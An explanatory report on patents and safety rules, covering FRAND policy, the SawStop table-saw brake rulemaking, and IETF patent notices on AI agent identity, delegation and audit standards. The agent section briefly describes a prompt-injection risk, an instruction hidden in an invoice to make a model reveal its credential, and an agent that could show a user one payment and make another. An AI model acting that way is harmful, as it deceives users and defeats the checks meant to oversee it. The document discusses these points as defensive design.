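The US government has changed its position several times on banning products that use FRAND patents. In 2013 the Justice Department and the patent office discouraged such bans, and the Obama administration overruled an import ban that Samsung had won against some older Apple devices. In 2019 the two agencies and NIST replaced that policy with one more favourable to patent owners, then withdrew it in 2022 without a replacement, which left the matter to the courts. In June 2025 the Justice Department and the patent office supported making bans easier to obtain in a Texas case against Samsung, *Radian v. Samsung*, though that case did not depend on a FRAND promise.

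In 2023 the European Commission proposed a regulation that would have created a public register of essential patents and checks on whether a sample of them were really essential. It would also have required up to nine months of talks on FRAND terms before most lawsuits. Groups representing manufacturers supported it, while Nokia and Ericsson, which earn large sums from patents, opposed it. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The 2015 *Huawei v. ZTE* ruling therefore still sets the main rules, and national courts apply them differently. The Munich court has published its own guidelines. According to Law360's *Munich's FRAND Guidance Deepens Divide In SEP Framework*, they give companies a clear way to challenge an offer but may widen the differences between European courts.

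Britain considered letting companies ask a court directly for a licensing rate. The UK IPO's *Consultation on Standard Essential Patents* (2025) explains that British courts first hold a series of technical trials on whether patents are valid, essential and infringed, so it can take many years before they consider the price. The UK government wanted a cheaper route, especially for small businesses, and also considered making companies provide information about the patents they had declared essential.

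On October 13, 2026, the government dropped both ideas. It also decided against limiting bans or checking for itself whether patents are essential, according to C4IP (2026), an American group that campaigns for strong patent rights. C4IP says the government found that complaints about the threat of bans were largely anecdotal and that bans rarely disrupted the British market. This rarity is weak evidence against hold-up, however, because companies may accept a patent holder's terms to avoid a ban.

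The government is instead exploring two milder measures. Judges could give an early view of FRAND terms within an existing case, and the Intellectual Property Office could offer non-binding opinions on whether a particular offer is FRAND. World IP Review's *UKIPO seeks views on proposed system for patent royalty rates* (2026) reports that the office was asking businesses for views on the opinion service by late October. Neither measure is in force yet.

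C4IP's *How the UK's Patent Licensing Proposals Could Upset the Licensing Ecosystem* (2026) objects that an early assessment adds time and cost if the parties still disagree, and that even a non-binding opinion could push negotiations towards the wrong price. Both could happen. C4IP also argues that there is little evidence voluntary negotiation is failing, but small companies that pay or abandon a product because they cannot afford a trial would leave little evidence. An official opinion could help such companies judge an offer. It would help the developers of a free security library much less, because they could not pay even a per-copy fee that the office considered fair.

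## Table-saw safety brakes: a patent and a mandatory safety rule

Telecommunications standards bodies ask for FRAND promises before they finish a standard. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates household products, had no such promise when it proposed that every new table saw sold to consumers should stop cutting almost as soon as it touches a finger. One company, SawStop, had more than 100 patents on ways to do this. The CPSC first received the idea in 2003 and dropped it in 2025, partly because of the patents.

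### How the brake works

A table saw has a circular blade that sticks up through a table, and the user pushes wood into the blade. SawStop's device puts a small electrical signal on the blade. Dry wood barely affects the signal, but skin changes it because skin conducts electricity much better. When the electronics detect the change, they trigger a brake that stops the blade, and the blade's momentum carries it below the table.

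CPSC engineers tested the device by pushing a rubber probe, in place of a finger, into a spinning blade at one metre per second. According to the CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023), the cuts in 11 tests were between 1.5 and 2.8 mm deep. At that speed the probe moves one millimetre per millisecond, so the blade stopped cutting within about three milliseconds. The CPSC proposed a limit of 3.5 mm because a cut that shallow does not reach nerves or arteries.

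After the brake fires, the user has to buy a new brake cartridge for about $95 and usually a new blade for $30 to $90. SawStop estimated that this happens about once in nine years of use. Wet wood and aluminium can also set off the brake, so the saws have a bypass mode that switches it off until the next restart.

### What table saws cost in injuries

US emergency departments treated about 26,500 people for table-saw blade injuries in 2017, and about 2,800 of them had lost a finger or other body part. The CPSC estimated that doctors' offices and other places treated another 22,700. It put the cost of a year's injuries at $3.97 billion, or about $80,650 per injury. Amputations accounted for 9% of the injuries but 55% of the cost.

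About 69% of that total is pain and suffering, which the CPSC estimated from jury awards. Medical bills and lost work come to about $1.2 billion a year.

### The voluntary standard

UL, an organisation that writes safety standards for electrical products, has a voluntary standard for table saws. Since 2010 the standard has called for a removable guard over the blade and a riving knife, a metal plate that keeps the cut wood from pinching the blade. Emergency departments nevertheless treated about 30,000 blade injuries a year from 2010 to 2021, with no clear trend. Many users take the guard off to see the cut or to make cuts that it obstructs. In 2017 about 89% of the injuries happened with no guard in use.

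UL held votes in 2015 and 2016 on requiring saws to detect contact and limit the cut to 4 mm. CPSC staff supported both proposals, but both failed. The CPSC's history of the votes doesn't explain why they failed, so the votes are weak evidence about the effect of patents. In 2017 UL published a voluntary test method for manufacturers.

The need for a brake was also disputed. A CPSC study of the 2017 injuries found the risk was about seven times higher on saws without the newer guards. The Power Tool Institute, a trade group whose members sell about 80% of American table saws, said this showed the voluntary standard was working. The CPSC gave more weight to national injury figures, which had stayed flat when they should have fallen as people replaced their old saws. It also suggested that buyers of the newer saws might be more careful. The CPSC's argument was stronger, but manufacturers could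 oppose a mandatory brake on these grounds without mentioning patents.

### Bosch's rival saw

Bosch developed the REAXX, a table saw that used a small explosive charge to drop the blade below the table. This didn't ruin the blade, and each $100 cartridge was good for two activations, so an accidental activation cost the user less than on a SawStop. In the CPSC's tests, the REAXX cut the probe 1.8 to 2.5 mm deep, about the same as SawStop's saw.

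SawStop filed a complaint in July 2015 with the US International Trade Commission (USITC), which can block imports that infringe American patents. USITC's *Certain Table Saws Incorporating Active Injury Mitigation Technology and Components Thereof* (2019) describes the case. SawStop asserted six patents and later withdrew two. A judge found that Bosch's saw infringed two of the remaining four, and that Bosch had not shown any of the claims to be invalid.

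On January 27, 2017, the ITC barred Bosch from importing the infringing saws and cartridges, and ordered its American subsidiary to stop selling them, for as long as the two patents lasted. The law required the ITC to consider the public interest before issuing these orders, and it found no public-interest reason to withhold them. Less than four months later, the CPSC proposed to make this kind of protection mandatory by requiring every table saw to pass a test that the barred Bosch saw passed.

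SawStop and Bosch settled in August 2018 on secret terms, but Bosch did not bring the saw back and later told the CPSC that it had no plans to do so. The ITC refused a request to change its orders, which stayed in place (USITC, *Notice of Commission Determination to Deny a Petition for a Modification Proceeding*, 2019). The saw clearly left the American market because of the patents, but it may have stayed away after the settlement because Bosch decided that it would not sell well enough.

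### Twenty years of rulemaking

By most accounts, SawStop's founders offered the device to large toolmakers before deciding to make saws themselves. In April 2003 Stephen Gass, the inventor, and several colleagues petitioned the CPSC to require this kind of protection on all table saws. SawStop's own saws went on sale the following year. The CPSC opened a formal proceeding in October 2011 and proposed a rule in May 2017. The published history does not include a reason for the 14 years between the petition and the proposed rule, so it cannot be used to determine how much of that time was due to patents.

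The 2017 proposal drew 437 comments, about 66 of which supported regulation. Woodworkers objected to the price and wanted to judge the risk for themselves. Businesses, trade groups and the government's advocate for small firms said the rule would create a monopoly, because manufacturers would have to license SawStop's technology or stop selling table saws.

The CPSC published a revised proposal in November 2023. It estimated these costs and benefits over the life of each saw:

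| Type of saw | Current price | Added cost per saw | Injury costs avoided per saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench (portable) | $129–$1,499 | $338–$1,210 | $3,153 |
| Contractor | $599–$2,000 | $531–$1,376 | $5,175 |
| Cabinet | $1,399–$5,000 | $576–$1,276 | $11,579 |

The added cost includes replacement parts and the loss to people who would no longer buy a saw. The last column assumes that the brake prevents 90% of injury costs. The CPSC announced net benefits of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year, but it calculated those figures by counting every injury as preventable. With the 90% adjustment, the range is about $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion.

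These costs exclude royalties, which the CPSC treated as a transfer between companies rather than a cost to society. This is a normal way to do the calculation, but it leaves out the manufacturers' main worry. The CPSC also said it could not estimate the royalty and had no power to license patents or control prices.

The CPSC expected the cheapest bench saws to more than double in price, to $400 or more, even without a royalty. It expected annual sales of table saws to fall by 17% to 50%. Cost would have been a serious objection to the rule even if SawStop had never owned a patent.

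### How patents changed the proposal

The CPSC answered the monopoly objection by pointing out that the rule required a saw only to limit the depth of the cut, not to use any particular technology. Felder, an Austrian manufacturer, had developed a system that senses a hand before it reaches the blade and uses electromagnets to throw the blade below the table. But Felder offered it only on saws that cost more than $25,000, so it was little help to a company selling $300 saws to hobbyists.

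A company could also invent its own system. The CPSC thought this would cost at least several hundred thousand dollars and perhaps several million, and the system would still have to avoid SawStop's patents, which Bosch had tried and failed to do. Seven of the 23 companies selling table saws in the United States were small, and the CPSC expected most of those seven to look for a licence. They would then pay royalties to a competitor, and the CPSC was not sure that they would get acceptable terms. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2024), which represents small businesses within the US government, predicted that most or all small manufacturers would leave the market.

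The patents most clearly affected the proposed rule's start date. A CPSC rule normally has to take effect within 180 days, but the CPSC proposed to wait 36 months because the technologies "currently are dominated by a single supplier". It wanted to give companies time to develop alternatives and negotiate licences, and to spread out the cost of redesigning their saws.

Richard Trumka, one of the commissioners, said that the three-year wait would mean 150,000 more severe injuries. That figure is too high, because it roughly equals three years of all medically treated injuries, many of which are minor cuts. The rule would also have applied only to newly made saws, and a bench saw lasts about ten years, so most of those injuries would have happened even without the wait.

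### The argument over licences

The commissioners voted 3–1 to publish the 2023 proposal. Peter Feldman, who voted against it, wrote to SawStop and its German owner, TTS, which had bought it in 2017, to ask whether they would license the necessary patents free or on FRAND terms (Feldman, 2023). His letter quotes the head of TTS's North American business, who had told the CPSC in 2019 that the company did not want to work out a licence structure while doing so might be "a futile exercise". He said TTS would be happy to discuss a licensing strategy that did not unduly harm SawStop's interests.

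SawStop would not set licence terms until a rule looked likely, and Feldman would not support a rule until SawStop had set them. SawStop also had a financial reason to wait, since a mandate would make its patents more valuable. Suppose a manufacturer earns $30 on each saw, and a brake would let it earn $10 more. Without a rule, it would pay at most $10 per saw for a licence. Under the rule, it could not sell the saw without a brake, so it might pay almost $40. This is a form of hold-up in which a legal requirement makes the licence necessary, as a technical standard does in telecommunications.

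Trumka called the patent issue a "red herring" in a statement attached to CPSC's *Minutes of Commission Meeting* (2023). He argued that the estimated benefits already assumed that companies would struggle to get licences. This was only partly true, because the staff had assumed higher prices and lower sales but had left out royalties and had not measured how much further prices would rise if many companies left the market.

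Trumka also suspected that large manufacturers already had what they needed to make safer saws. Bosch, Hitachi, Stanley Black and Decker, and Techtronic Industries had worked on the problem in a joint venture, and he thought all four might have rights to the results. He suggested they might be holding back because selling one safer saw could expose them to lawsuits from people injured by their other models. He asked the companies for their licences and patents.

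Some of this information reached the CPSC late. In December 2023, Feldman noted that SawStop and Felder had replied and that the patent details needed study (*Statement of Commissioner Peter A. Feldman on Proposed Table Saw Rule*). The Power Tool Institute asked for 60 more days to comment and got 30. In February 2024, Stuart reported on a tool news site that manufacturers said SawStop had refused to license its safety technology to them (*Companies Allege SawStop Refused to License Safety Tech*).

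### SawStop offers one patent

On February 28, 2024, SawStop promised to give US patent 9,724,840 to the public on the day the rule took effect (SawStop, 2024). Its chief executive, Matt Howard, said that opponents of the rule had called this patent their main obstacle. *Safety Commission Drops Planned Consumer Table Saw Rule*, in the construction trade magazine ENR, reports that the patent lasts until 2033. The rule would have taken effect in 2027 if the CPSC had finished it in 2024, so SawStop was offering to give up about six years of protection.

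The timing made the offer less useful than it sounds. Manufacturers needed the three years before the rule took effect to design and test their saws, but the patent would still have been in force then, and building even a prototype could have infringed it. SawStop might not have objected, but its promise applied only from the effective date.

The offer also covered only one patent. At a CPSC hearing, Howard said he did not know of any others that would stop companies from developing this kind of technology. "We are not a gatekeeper," he said. When commissioners pressed him to commit to licensing the rest, he called the topic "moot".

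In May 2024 SawStop sued Felder for infringing three other patents. *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak* (2024) said the lawsuit proved that SawStop was a gatekeeper after all. The CPSC had cited Felder's system as evidence that manufacturers had an alternative, so the lawsuit undermined its main answer to the monopoly objection. ENR reported in 2025 that most of SawStop's patents had expired, but a company planning a new saw would still have had to check the rest.

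NIST could threaten to replace Kyber with NTRU, but the CPSC had no comparable alternative to offer manufacturers. The CPSC also asked about licences only after drafting the rule.

In April 2024 two members of Congress, one from each party, introduced a bill to delay the rule until five years after SawStop's patents expired or became open to other manufacturers. With the last patent expiring in 2033, the bill could have delayed the rule until 2038. Bills to require the brake in California and Illinois had already stalled, with manufacturers raising the same objections about price and monopoly.

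### The CPSC withdraws the rule

Feldman became acting chairman in January 2025, after the change of administration. The CPSC announced on August 20 that it was dropping the rule. Its *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly, Unsupported, and Anti-Competitive Rulemakings* (2025) objects to rules that raise costs, reduce competition or help foreign competitors. Under the formal notice, published in the Federal Register (2025) on September 29, any future attempt would have to start with a new proposal. Consumer advocates called the decision "politics and cruelty", according to ConsumerAffairs' *CPSC drops key safety rules on table saws, off-road vehicles*.

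In January 2026 CPSC (2026) listed the rule's withdrawal among its achievements, saying that the withdrawal had prevented a monopoly by a foreign patent holder. It described the rule as requiring "a single patented active-injury-mitigation technology". That is wrong, because the text allowed any technology that met the limit, although most manufacturers might plausibly have had to use the patented one.

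The CPSC would probably have dropped the table-saw rule in 2025 even without the patents. On the same day, it dropped proposed rules on off-road vehicles and aerosol dusters for reasons unrelated to patents. Its new leadership wanted fewer regulations, and even a royalty-free brake would have doubled the price of the cheapest saws. But the patents gave opponents an argument that appealed to people who were not against regulation, and SawStop's refusal to offer licensing terms on its other patents made that argument much harder to answer.

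SawStop's promise depended on the rule and lapsed with it. The company kept the patent, so other manufacturers still need permission to use the patented technology, even in brakes they add voluntarily.

### Would anyone have built it without a patent?

Gass says SawStop spent millions of dollars on research and development. In Extreme How-To's *ITC Confirms Bosch Infringes SawStop Patents*, he thanks the US patent system for "protecting and encouraging our safety innovations". The argument is that a small company would not risk that money if Bosch or Stanley Black and Decker could copy the result and sell it for less.

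Some evidence supports this. Large companies had been selling table saws for decades, but the first saw with this kind of protection came from a newcomer. If Trumka was right that established manufacturers feared lawsuits, they had a reason not to develop a brake even if developing it cost them nothing. A newcomer had no older saws to be sued over, but it needed a way to earn back its investment.

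Trumka also said that the inventor, working alone, went from the idea to a prototype in less than a month. This suggests that the idea cost little to develop and that most of the money went into turning it into a product. Gass told the CPSC's consultants that tooling cost about $200,000 for SawStop's first large saw and $700,000 for its first bench saw. A patent helps a company recover these costs too, though a company that is first to market can recover some of them without one.

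Even if the brake would not exist without a patent, SawStop did not necessarily need to keep Bosch's saw off the market. A reasonable royalty on each REAXX would also have rewarded the invention, and buyers would have had a second choice. The government could also have bought the patents. With net benefits of more than a billion dollars a year, even a payment of several hundred million would have been worth it, but the CPSC had no authority to make such a deal without Congress.

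### The seat-belt comparison

People who think SawStop should have opened its patents often point to Volvo, which introduced the three-point seat belt in 1959. The usual story is that Volvo patented the belt and then let every other carmaker use it for free. That story is vague about the exact terms.

Volvo made its money from cars, and a reputation for safety could help it sell them even if its competitors had the same seat belt. SawStop, by contrast, had only the brake to set its saws apart. If it had let other companies use the brake for free in 2004, larger ones could have put it in cheaper saws and driven SawStop out of business.

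Free access to the design was also not enough to get people to wear seat belts. The US government required belts in new cars from 1968, but only a minority of American drivers wore them in the early 1980s, before states began to require it. A saw brake works automatically, so a rule for manufacturers alone would have protected anyone who bought a new saw and left the brake switched on.

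## Patent claims on AI agent identity, permission and audit standards

Inventors are applying for patents related to AI agents while engineers are still drafting the standards, and most of the applications are secret. Saw manufacturers could at least read SawStop's patents when the CPSC first proposed to make brakes compulsory, because SawStop had by then been selling saws for 13 years. In 2026 at least 13 people and companies notified the IETF of patent applications related to identifying agents, limiting what they may do or recording what they did. These mechanisms, along with ways for a person to stop an agent, make up agent safety infrastructure.

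### One payment by an agent

Suppose Maria, an office manager, asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoice for $4,800. The agent passes her request to a language model, which selects the company's payment service as the tool. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how existing standards can govern an action like this from start to finish. Its six authors work for companies including Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and Okta, which sells login systems.

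The agent first has to prove its identity. It has a unique identifier, which looks like a web address, and a credential that ties this identifier to a cryptographic key. The credential expires quickly, so a thief has little time to use it. The language model must never have access to the credential, because someone could hide an instruction in the invoice telling the model to reveal it.

The agent also has to show that Maria gave it authority. Many websites already use the OAuth 2.0 standard to let one service act for a user on another. Maria logs in to an authorisation server and approves the access the agent requests. The server then gives the agent a token that identifies both Maria and the agent, and the agent never receives her password.

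The payment service checks the token and decides whether this agent may make this payment for Maria. If several smaller programs handle the payment, the service can exchange the token for a narrower one that works only for this transaction. A thief who found the narrower token in a log file could not use it to pay someone else or change the amount.

The authorisation server may require Maria's explicit confirmation for an amount as large as $4,800. It can send a request to her phone and wait for her answer. If she only clicks a button in the agent's own window, the agent must not treat that as permission, since the authorisation server has no proof of the click.

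After the payment, an auditor needs a record of which agent acted, for whom, what it asked to do and what the system decided. Mih (2026), in *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT*, proposes a format for such records. The format distinguishes a payment the agent sent from one whose result the agent observed. It also covers refused actions, because a log containing only successes cannot show that a check stopped anything. The company that runs the agent computes a digital fingerprint of the record and signs it, so anyone can detect a later change.

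If somebody steals Maria's phone the next day, her company can revoke the agent's authority by sending a security signal to the services involved. Each service must then stop accepting the tokens it has stored.

The agent, the authorisation server and the payment service may come from three companies. They can complete these steps only if they use compatible tokens, confirmation requests and signals, so a patent on one step could affect all three companies.

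### Fifteen patent notices

The IETF titles each patent notice with the holder's name, the words "Statement about IPR related to" and the name of a draft. The 15 notices described here date from February to August 2026 and are only a sample.

Most of the patent claims concern identity or delegated authority. Ironstead Group (2026) applied for a patent on a file format that describes an agent's identity and permissions. Goswami (2026) applied for one on tokens that carry an agent's identity and intended task, and Wei (2026) for one on certificates that combine identity with delegated authority. Glyphzero (2026) covers the delegation of authority to agents, and Reece (2026) covers such delegation across organisations. Emerson (2026) proposes that users deliver credentials to their agents themselves. Ericsson (2026) covers a method of authenticating programs that communicate with small connected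 devices such as sensors.

Nivalto (2026) and Das (2026) address enforcing limits at the moment an agent acts. Mih's notice concerns the record described above, and Tsyrulnikov (2026) proposes issuing a signed receipt each time a model processes a request. NirvanAI (2026) describes a protocol for statements of trust based on behaviour, and Flores (2026) describes a seal that shows provenance.

| Date in 2026 | Holder | Mechanism | Licensing position |
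|---|---|---|---|
| February 18 | Ironstead Group | Description of an agent's identity and permissions | Royalty-free |
| March 3 | Tsyrulnikov | Signed receipt for each use of a model | Royalty-free |
| April 4 | NirvanAI | Trust statements based on behaviour | Royalty-free for the core protocol |
| April 10 | Nivalto | Cryptographic limits on an agent's actions | Unwilling to commit |
| April 14 | Goswami | Tokens for agent identity and intent | Royalty-free |
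| June 13 | Mih | Record of an agent's action | Royalty-free |
| July 1 | Emerson | Delivery of credentials by the user | Case by case, royalties possible |
| July 7 | Ericsson | Authentication for agents that use small devices | FRAND, fee possible |
| July 30 | Glyphzero | Proof of delegation and of each request's origin | Royalty-free |
| July 30 | Reece | Delegation across organisations | Royalty-free |
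| August 3 | Flores | Provenance seal and register | No licence needed |
| August 19 | Wei | Certificate for identity and delegated authority | Royalty-free |
| August 30 | Das | Final checks before tool calls and other actions | FRAND, fee possible |
| August 31 | Das | Control over the release of AI model information | FRAND, fee possible |
| August 31 | Das | The same, for OpenAI and Anthropic models | FRAND, fee possible |

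Eight notices offer royalty-free licences, and in another the holder states that nobody needs a licence. Four offer FRAND terms that may include a fee, and Das filed three of those. Emerson will negotiate case by case, and Nivalto has made no licensing commitment. The table gives the terms that Mih and Flores first filed, but both have since updated their notices.

The number of notices is a poor measure of the number of inventions. The IETF posted several notices on Mih's draft on June 15 and several more on July 6. Wei filed again on August 24 for a version of the certificate in another format, according to IETF's *History for IPR disclosure* (2026).

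IETF rules normally prevent a working group from making a security mechanism mandatory if implementers may have to pay for it. The mechanisms covered by the six notices without a free offer could therefore usually be included only as options. Those covered by the other nine could be mandatory under this rule, but a free licence can still have conditions that free software projects cannot accept, as happened with Sender ID. Five of the eight royalty-free notices state only the option that the holder selected on the form, so a developer would have to ask whether users must sign anything.

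Flores went furthest to reassure developers, by promising to make no patent claims on the mechanisms in the draft and publishing code under a licence that includes patent rights. NirvanAI's offer covers the format of the trust statements but not the company's own algorithm for measuring behaviour, which the protocol does not require. A developer could exchange the statements freely but might have to invent another way to produce them. RedPhone had divided its patent claims in a similar way, which did not reassure GnuTLS's developers.

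Emerson wrote that different implementers may get different terms. Das limits the FRAND promise to patent claims that are necessary to implement an adopted IETF specification. Das would also consider free licences for governments' non-commercial safety work, but only under separate written agreements. Ericsson is the best equipped of the holders to collect royalties, since it already earns large sums from patents. But its notice concerns a draft addressed to a research group on connected devices, and such groups do not write standards.

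### The Nivalto application

Nivalto disclosed a patent application dated December 16, 2025, titled "Capability-Bound Keys for Non-Loosening Agent Capability Envelopes". The title suggests a cryptographic key tied to a set of permissions that an agent can narrow but not widen. For example, an agent that may spend $5,000 could let a second agent spend $500, and the second agent could not raise its own limit. Engineers cannot read the application, but Nivalto's draft describes the technical design.

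The application may not contain any patent claims yet, because it is a US provisional application, which reserves a filing date for one year. The patent office does not examine provisional applications or require them to include claims. Flores, for instance, stated that "no claims have been drafted" for the application in that notice. Eight of the 13 holders relied on provisional applications.

To keep the December 2025 date, Nivalto normally has to file a full application by December 16, 2026. The patent office would then usually publish it 18 months after the original date, in June 2027. If Nivalto wants protection only in the United States, it can ask the office not to publish the application, and outsiders might not see the claims until the office grants a patent.

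Nivalto could still rewrite the published claims during examination to cover anything that its original description supports, including features that had since become popular. An engineer who found in June 2027 that a product fell outside the claims would have to keep checking until the patent office finished its examination.

If Nivalto does not file in time, the provisional application lapses and the public may never see it. Nivalto could apply again with a later date, but its own draft, public by April 2026, would then count as an earlier publication. As with RSA, that could rule out patents in most countries, though Nivalto would still have a one-year grace period in the United States.

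Nivalto cannot stop anyone from using the mechanism while its application is pending. It has not refused to license a future patent, but it told the IETF that it had not finalised its position and was reserving all its rights. A company designing a product in 2026 therefore cannot estimate the royalty or rule out being refused a licence, and might reasonably choose a different method of limiting agents.

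### Advice to claim the compulsory steps

In *Agent interoperability protocols as the next standard essential patent frontier*, patent lawyers Gorgin and Josyula (2026) advise patent applicants to work out which parts of a protocol are likely to become mandatory and to describe those parts in detail. They consider a claim on the "mandatory handshake" between an AI agent and a tool much more valuable than a general claim on an agent using a tool.

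Their examples of such steps include checking permissions or asking for confirmation before a sensitive action, and checking credentials before giving access to data. These steps protect Maria from a mistaken or fraudulent payment. A manufacturer can avoid a patent on a convenience feature by leaving the feature out, but leaving out a confirmation step would make the agent less safe and might make it incompatible with other products.

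Gorgin and Josyula, who work at the law firm Sterne Kessler, also advise applicants to include many examples of permission exchanges and failures. Applicants may not add new technical material after filing, but if the original application contains enough examples, they can later rewrite the claims to match the finished standard.

Das's main application has about 8,598 pages and describes nearly 300 embodiments and scenarios, covering AI agents, satellites, financial systems and robots. At two minutes a page, an engineer would need about seven working weeks to read it. Most of this material may never become a patent. Das filed an international application, which can lead to patents only in the countries where the applicant pursues it, and wrote that personal savings would not cover the cost of doing so in every country.

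In general, a company directly infringes a method claim only if it performs every step or is responsible for whoever performs the others. Suppose a claim requires an agent to request a payment, an authorisation server to ask the user and a payment service to record the result. If three independent companies each perform one step, probably none of them directly infringes. Gorgin and Josyula therefore suggest writing separate sets of claims for the agent's host, the tool, the identity manager and the customer, so that any one of them could infringe the patent by itself.

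Gorgin and Josyula's firm prepares patent applications, so it benefits if companies file more of them. But they also warn that enforcing a patent too early could discourage people from adopting the protocol that would make the patent valuable. A patent owner who followed this reasoning would wait until companies depended on the protocol, which could lead to hold-up. A few years without lawsuits would therefore be weak evidence that an agent standard is free of patent problems.

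They add that owners may be able to exclude competitors without going to court, by withholding certification or access to a shared registry. This could be especially effective for agent identity, because other services may refuse to deal with an agent whose identity they cannot verify. Gorgin and Josyula recommend agreeing on rules for disclosure and basic licensing commitments before these protocols become essential.

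### The working group's draft

Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and many never become standards. When a working group adopts a draft, the draft's name normally begins with "draft-ietf". None of the drafts in the 15 notices had such a name. Mih's draft was still an individual submission on November 25, 2026, after six revisions. Reece's draft, *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026), was still named after its author after a revision in August.

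The draft by Kasselman and colleagues, which describes how to handle an action like Maria's payment, has progressed further. The IETF's WIMSE group, which works on identity for programs rather than people, adopted it, and draft-ietf-wimse-aims has since replaced it. Neither version appears in any of the 15 notices. The July 2026 text was intended to become an informational document, so it would offer guidance rather than set an Internet standard.

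Patent claims may still apply to the adopted draft, because a patent covers a mechanism wherever people use it, not only in the document its owner named. Reece's draft is addressed to the same WIMSE group, and the related patent application has a very broad title, "Method and Process of Authorizing Actions of Computational Agents". In the notice, Reece offered free licences for implementing that draft. If the group borrowed the mechanism for draft-ietf-wimse-aims, it would need to make sure the offer covered that document too.

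The adopted draft's best protection against patent claims is that it contains few new inventions. Kasselman and colleagues wrote the July text to show how existing standards fit together, and described one aim as "consolidation of prior art". They mainly wanted to keep engineers from duplicating work, but the approach also helps with patents. OAuth 2.0 dates from 2012, so nobody who applied for a patent in 2025 or 2026 can validly claim what it already described. McGrew and colleagues relied on old publications for the same reason when they wrote their elliptic-curve specification.

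New patents could matter more where existing standards leave gaps. The protocol that sends a confirmation request to Maria's phone works when the agent starts the process, but is poorly suited to confirmations needed halfway through a task. Kasselman and colleagues also leave open how to turn a request in ordinary language into a list of permissions. Engineers will have to solve both problems, and they or their employers may patent the solutions.

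Mih's application, "Preview-and-commit equivalence for verified side-effecting operations", may already cover part of this area. The title suggests a way to check that an agent's action matches what it showed the user beforehand. This would be useful for confirmations, because an agent could otherwise show Maria one payment and make another. Mih has offered the patent rights free to people who implement the draft on action records, but a separate standard for confirmations might need its own promise of free rights.

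### Earlier publications as a defence

Prior art is whatever was available to the public before an inventor applied for a patent. A claim is invalid if a single earlier source contains all its elements, or if combining earlier ideas to produce the claimed invention would have been obvious to a skilled engineer.

Suppose an applicant claims a method in which an agent receives a token, adds a restriction that later holders cannot remove, and passes the token to another agent. Google researchers published a design that does this, called macaroons, in 2014. A server uses a secret key to compute a signature for a token. To add a limit of $500, the holder computes a new signature from the limit and the old signature, using a function that is practically impossible to reverse. The holder passes on only the new signature, so later holders cannot recover the old one and remove the limit.

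The next holder cannot recover the old signature, so it cannot remove the limit. It can still add a stricter limit of $200 by repeating the calculation. The server knows the original key, so it can check the final signature by recomputing every step.

Specifying that an AI agent holds the token would probably not save the claim, because the calculation is the same for any program. A narrower claim might survive if it added a new way to tie the restriction to the agent's own key, but other developers could avoid that patent more easily, for example by using ordinary macaroons. Prior art would therefore reduce the threat from this kind of patent, even if it did not eliminate the threat.

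An examiner could also cite two recent drafts against any later claims that cover the same methods. *Agent Identity Protocol* (Cao and Arango Gutierrez, 2026) proposed another design for agent identity and policy enforcement on March 16, six weeks before the date of Glyphzero's application. The July text by Kasselman and colleagues appeared before Reece and Wei filed the applications in their notices. A rival draft may also give engineers a substitute for a patented mechanism, unless its authors or someone else holds patent rights in it.

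Patent examiners have limited time and may not find a relevant Internet-Draft. If the patent office then grants the patent, a volunteer who maintains an agent library may be as cautious about implementing what it claims as OpenSSL's developers were about point compression.

### Limits on software patents

American courts can also reject a patent because it claims an abstract idea. In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), the US Supreme Court rejected patents on using a computer as an intermediary to reduce risk in financial trades. Under the Alice test, a court first asks whether a claim is directed to an abstract idea. If it is, the court asks whether the claim adds something inventive beyond carrying out that idea on an ordinary computer.

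Businesses required a manager's approval for large payments long before they had computers. A patent claim on software that requires approval before an agent spends more than $1,000 would therefore be vulnerable. A claim on a new cryptographic token that prevents an agent from raising its own limit would be less vulnerable, because it could count as an improvement in computer security.

In April 2025, the federal appeals court for patents applied this test to machine learning in *Recentive v. Fox* and rejected patents on using ordinary machine-learning methods to schedule events and television programmes. *Navigating the New Landscape of AI Patent Protection*, by the law firm Baker Botts, says the decision further narrows the AI claims that applicants can defend.

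The patent office has made AI patents easier to obtain. *Recalibrating AI Patent Strategy*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes an August 2025 memo that limited examiners' use of a common objection, that a person could perform the claimed method mentally. But the following month, according to Baker Botts, the appeals court wrote that the office's guidance "is not binding on this Court". The office may therefore grant patents on agent permissions that a court would later invalidate.

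A large company can afford to test a patent claim in court, while a small developer may pay for a licence or remove the feature. The Alice test applies only in the United States, so it would not affect Wei's two Chinese applications.

Gorgin and Josyula's advice to describe detailed protocol steps should also help applicants pass the Alice test, since specific technical methods are harder to dismiss as abstract ideas. Prior art is likely to be a bigger obstacle than the Alice test for applications written this way.

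### Patents that the notices would miss

The growth in AI patents suggests that more claims are coming. AI-related US filings rose by more than 50% between February 2024 and April 2025, according to a report by the patent data company IFI Claims cited in *How Agentic AI Is Testing The Limits Of Patent Law* (Carey, 2025). That figure covers AI in general, so it does not show how many applications concern agent permissions or audit records.

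Any count made in December 2026 will also miss most recent applications, because publication is delayed by 18 months and many applications first filed after early June 2025 are still secret. MCP, a widely used protocol for connecting agents to tools, appeared in November 2024, and A2A, which connects agents to each other, followed in April 2025. Patent applications filed in response to the success of these protocols are probably too recent to be public.

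Ericsson is the only large company in the sample, but this is weak evidence about what other large companies own. A company that doesn't participate in the IETF could hold patents on agent permissions, or on guardrails that block unsafe actions, without filing a notice. The adopted WIMSE draft is at less risk from undisclosed patents held by its authors' employers, because the authors must disclose relevant patents they know about. But Amazon's and OpenAI's portfolios are too large for an engineer to know in full.

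Judging by the findings of Simcoe and colleagues, the individuals and small companies in the sample may be more willing to sue than a large company. None of the 13 holders can sue for infringement until a patent office grants a patent, so we could not infer their plans from an absence of lawsuits over these applications so far.

Other patent promises concern standards written outside the IETF. GLACIS Technologies publishes the OVERT standard and has two provisional patent applications on methods described in the standard. One, from November 2025, covers producing evidence about an AI system's configuration and safety. The other, from March 2026, includes controls on when one agent may create another. The company's patent covenant applies to people who follow a version of OVERT published by GLACIS or its successor. A developer who changes the mechanism may lose that protection, as with the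 Ding licence for Kyber.

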